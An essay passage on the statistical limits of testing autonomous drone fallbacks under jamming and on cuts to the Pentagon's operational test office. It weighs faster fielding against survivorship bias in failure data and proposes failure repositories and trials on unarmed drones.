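Public tests of autonomy without a link are far too small to show that failures are rare. The Swedish trial of January 2026 was a single attempt with no reported jamming, and one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Ukraine's test of terminal guidance gave each company only three attempts. In the larger 2026 simulation of slow spoofing, all 80 attacks were detected, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 4%, but that limit applies only to the kinds of attack simulated. Combat in Ukraine involves far more jamming, but public figures often leave out the failed attempts.

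The public in the United States can now check less. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the operational test office had removed all its public reports from its website.

The office is also smaller. In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered it to eliminate functions that the law did not require and to cut civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

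GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. Staff took on more programmes, some in areas where they lacked expertise. Scanlon (2026) reported in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that these areas included electronic warfare. Tests under jamming need that expertise most. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, according to the same article.

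The Pentagon argues that the cuts save money, and GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. In a letter on the U.S. Senate website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation. The cuts matter especially for fallbacks because the directive relies on this office to order retesting of changed states and transitions.

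### Can faster fielding supply the missing data?

Supporters of faster fielding can argue that testers will never collect enough data on a range. An army that flies 1,000 missions a day flies 300,000 in ten months, against a real enemy whose jammers change from week to week. Delay also leaves troops without a system that might protect them. Even senators who want more testing accept part of this argument. Coons and Reed (2026) write in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that "the strategic threat environment demands speed".

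Missions produce useful data only if someone records the failures, and failed drones often do not come back. Suppose a fallback runs 1,000 times and fails 50 times, and 45 of those failures destroy the drone and its log. The surviving records show 5 failures in 955 uses, or about 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%. Drones should therefore send a short record when a fallback starts, if any link remains. Crews should also report every drone that disappears.

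The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. Near misses reveal faults before anyone is hurt, and testers can then inject the same faults on a range. To calculate failure rates, the repository would also need to include how many times each fallback ran, because 30 failures are 10% of 300 uses but 0.1% of 30,000.

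The proposal's future is uncertain. According to POGO, by mid-September 2026 the House had passed its own version of the bill 216–212, but a 50–46 Senate vote had failed to bring the committee's version to the floor.

Frequent updates also weaken the case for learning in the field. If developers change the fallback every month, and 1% of 1,000 daily missions use it, each version runs only about 300 times. Even if none of those runs fail, they rule out only failure rates above 1%. Data from older versions still helps if the changes are small, but somebody has to judge whether they are small enough.

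GAO has recommended that testers join a programme early, test repeatedly as the design changes, and keep getting input from users. They would also use digital twins, which are computer models of the real system. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing and engineering policy, accepted five in part and rejected one.

An army could first test its fallbacks on unarmed drones, whose failures usually destroy equipment rather than kill people. The drones could run the weapon software and record each decision to attack or hold fire, and officers could then compare these decisions with the video. The flights would expose the software to real jamming and let trials accumulate before it could harm anyone. The fuze and release mechanism would still need separate trials on a range.
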